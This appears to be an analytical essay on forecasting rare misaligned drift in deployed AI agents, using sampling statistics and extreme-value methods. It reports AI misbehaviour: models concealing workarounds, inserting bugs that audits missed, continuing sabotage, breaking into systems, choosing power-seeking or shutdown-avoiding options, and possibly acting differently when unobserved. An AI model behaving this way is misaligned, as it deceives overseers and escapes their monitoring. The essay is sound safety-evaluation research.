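To forecast drift from the effect of a seeded push, a tester has to observe a good deal of ordinary use anyway, so it may be simpler to drop the push and extrapolate from ordinary use alone. The main obstacle is that a tester might observe only a few thousand runs, while a company may plan a million, and serious drift may occur in only a handful of that million.

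### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose 3,000 copies of the purchasing agent each complete a run with their own notes, and none of them starts to neglect safety. If a share $p$ of all runs go wrong, the chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of $n$ sampled runs shows drift, the 95% upper confidence limit on the drift rate is about $3/n$ for large $n$. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is about 0.1%, so a company planning a million runs can't exclude drift in 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. With 10 runs per condition, as in the coding study, the limit would be about 26% for a condition with no drift.

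The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But the calculation also assumes that the tester would notice every failure. If the monitoring catches only one in five, 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as about 0.5%. Developers do miss failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

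### Learning from near misses

Counting failures treats all clean runs alike, even those that came close to going wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of this lost information by testing each query many times. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers the same request 1,000 times and gives dangerous instructions twice, the elicitation probability is 0.002. A tester who asked only once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

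Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest values in a small sample show how quickly these probabilities rise toward the top of the distribution. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest value marks roughly the top 1% and the highest marks roughly the top 0.1%. The difference between them gives some idea of how high the top 0.001% might be.

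Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper ends of very different distributions take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel form. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that

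$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants from the fit. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same proportion.

Suppose that one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold step in rarity, it reaches 2.25 and then 1.69, so the forecast for one query in 100,000 is $10^{-1.69}$, or about 1 in 50. If one query in 1,000 had reached only 1 in 8,000, the same calculation would give about 1 in 5,200. A tester who asked each query once would probably have seen no failures in either case, and could not have told the two cases apart.

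### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also forecast how many queries would have a probability above a given threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment. Even if each query has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 100,000 queries is 86%.

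In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received system prompts that gave it various personalities and ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. It then answered multiple-choice questions, each with an option to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

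| Forecast | Top ten scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

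Using the top scores was clearly better, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore often good but occasionally useless, and a company with a single forecast can't tell which kind it has. The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

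The error for misaligned choices was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 when no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a company would need a forecast. The system prompts are the part of the study closest to natural drift, because nobody wrote them to cause harm. The queries about dangerous substances were attacks, so in that part the researchers used a small sample of attacks to predict a larger one.

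No forecast extended more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its sample. Jones and colleagues think the method would work for billions of queries, but checking this would require running that many.

### Sampling compared with searching

Jones and colleagues compare their method with optimising for bad behaviour, for example by searching for the worst prompt. They argue that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and that it can miss real ones because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops before it reaches the worst. The strange string that makes the purchasing agent ignore safety records would be an example of the first problem, and the pressured trading test that missed Qwen's inherited drift was an example of the second.

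Sampling avoids the irrelevant failures because every query in the sample comes from the use in question, but it depends on later use resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the later queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, but warn that users may put models to new uses as capabilities improve.

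Neither assumption is safe in general, and Jones and colleagues suggest trading one off against the other. For natural drift, sampling seems the better starting point because its assumption can be checked. A company can compare this month's orders with last month's, but it can't easily tell whether a search has missed something worse.

### Why a run is harder to sample than a reply

All these forecasts concerned single replies. To find the elicitation probability of a whole run, a tester would have to repeat the run many times. If a run has 300 purchases, even one pass through 3,000 runs takes 900,000 purchases. Testing saved copies of the agent's memory from the end of each run, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, would take less work. It would show how risky the agent had become by then, but not how much that memory depended on chance.

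The steps within a run also depend on one another. If ten agents make 300 purchases each, a tester who treats all 3,000 purchases as independent will put the limit at 0.1%. But a note written in the first week can affect every later purchase, so the tester has seen only ten independent histories. The limit on the share of histories that go wrong is still 26%.

Agents that share a memory are not independent either. Suppose 3,000 agents work in groups of 100, and each group has one file of notes. A common rule of thumb for the number of independent observations is

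$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(g-1)r},$$

where $g$ is the size of a group and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in it. If $r$ is 0.1, the 3,000 agents are worth about 275 independent ones, and a clean sample allows a failure rate of about 1.1%. If the agents in a group always drift together, they are worth only 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

The correlation may well be high. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It concludes that when one copy of a model becomes misaligned because of its context, other copies are likely to become misaligned too. If so, a company would see long periods without failures, followed by many failures at once, much as correlated pushes make large drift come in clusters.

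The extreme-value fit also can't extrapolate from short histories to long ones, only from few queries to many. A tester could watch a million runs of 50 rounds without learning what happens at round 60, where the customer-service agent had started giving away refunds.

### Situations that only deployment creates

Redwood Research argues that a model may start with largely benign motivations and still adopt dangerous ones on rare inputs that occur only in deployment. Its example is a model that becomes ambitiously misaligned when given a particularly ambitious real-world task. Such a model would not need to deceive its testers, since nothing in the tests would bring out the dangerous motivation.

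Sampling, like adversarial testing, can miss the situation that triggers drift. If that situation arises in one run in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 runs has only a 3% chance of containing it, while a million runs will contain about ten cases. Extrapolating from the highest scores in the smaller sample doesn't help, because those scores come from other situations and may follow a different trend.

Developers also reason that if earlier models never went wrong in this way, the next one probably won't. Redwood considers this somewhat reasonable if past deployments represent the coming one, but thinks rising capabilities weaken the argument. That seems right, because a more capable model gets harder tasks and more access. The improvement that justifies a new release therefore also makes the old sample less representative.

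Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), concedes much of this. It distinguishes models that pursue bad aims consistently from models that do so only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers its audits, which include adversarial scenarios, less informative about the second kind if those contexts are narrow, because the model may be genuinely aligned in almost everything an auditor tries. To catch this kind of failure, it relies more on monitoring its own staff's real use of the model. Real work avoids the problem of models that behave better when they recognise a test, though Anthropic notes that it may be less varied and less adversarial than other evaluations.

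This monitoring covered a large enough sample to catch very rare behavior. Anthropic found Mythos Preview being dishonest about workarounds it had used, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its replies, or under two in a million. A test of 3,000 independent replies would have had at most a 0.6% chance of including one such reply.

As an exercise, Anthropic also trained a model to start introducing bugs into code only once it had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this. Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, but says that its current internal use would not meet them. Neither the audit nor a sample of that internal use would therefore have revealed the behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, but only when it occurred, which is too late to predict it.

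Anthropic concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It attributes the remaining risk from narrow contexts to changes in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of a new tool. The section on change during deployment is mostly about what would stop misalignment from spreading, which Anthropic had already covered in its February 2026 risk report. The section gives no estimate of how often such misalignment would begin.

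In the Mythos report, Anthropic also expects that a model that attempted serious sabotage once would probably do so again, giving its monitors several chances to catch it. To support this, Anthropic supposes that the model decides independently at each of $n$ good opportunities and attacks with probability $1/n$, the rate at which exactly one attack is most likely. For large $n$, the chances of no attack, one attack and several attacks are about 37%, 37% and 26%. Anthropic correctly points out that none or several is more likely than exactly one. But among the cases with any attack, 58% have only one. At lower attack rates that share is even higher, so a company shouldn't count on a second chance to catch rare drift.

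In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the new report, Anthropic still rates the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in narrow contexts as low, but it is less confident in this than in its claim about misalignment across many contexts. The blogger thezvi finds the supporting arguments weak because they rest mostly on Anthropic's experience so far. He adds that the triggering context might be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which would be narrow during testing but very common afterwards.

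### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A search can identify an input that causes drift, and a sample of ordinary use can show how often that input occurs. Together they can measure rates that neither could measure alone. Suppose a tester finds that the purchasing agent sometimes stops checking safety records after a supplier apologises for an accident and offers a discount. If the apology and discount occur together in one run in 1,000, and cause lasting drift in one in 100 of those runs, the overall rate is one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case by sampling alone, the tester would need about 300,000 ordinary runs.

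Measuring the two parts separately takes far fewer runs. In the records of 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would find about ten such apologies. In 1,000 trial runs with an apology added, about ten agents would drift. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 45% of that estimate, from 11,000 runs. This works only if the added apology has the same effect as a real one, so the tester should copy the wording and the surrounding events from real cases.

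The same approach could help interpret a result in the Mythos report. When an outside partner had an early version of Mythos Preview continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, the model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic considers the result significant but not directly applicable, because the earlier sabotage was artificial. Counting how often real sessions contain anything similar would show how much weight the result deserves.

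Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog raise the same issue about failures they found by deliberate search. How much such a failure should change one's view of deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. The researchers also warn against comparing models by their failure rates in these scenarios, because they tailored many of them to particular models, much as the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because one classifier got them wrong. Ranking agents by natural drift would require both a separate search for each agent and the frequencies from ordinary use.

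Samples can also guide the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two models should generate attacks on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts picked correctly 79% of the time. To look for drift, a tester could vary the ordinary runs that came closest to going wrong, instead of writing hostile notes from scratch.

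The clean runs provide the only limit on drift from inputs that no search has found and no sample contains. That limit falls as the company observes more runs, provided the work stays the same. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the forecast as new queries arrive, which would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in use. For the purchasing agent, the company could save a copy of the memory every week, run the same test purchases many times with each copy, and repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of order.
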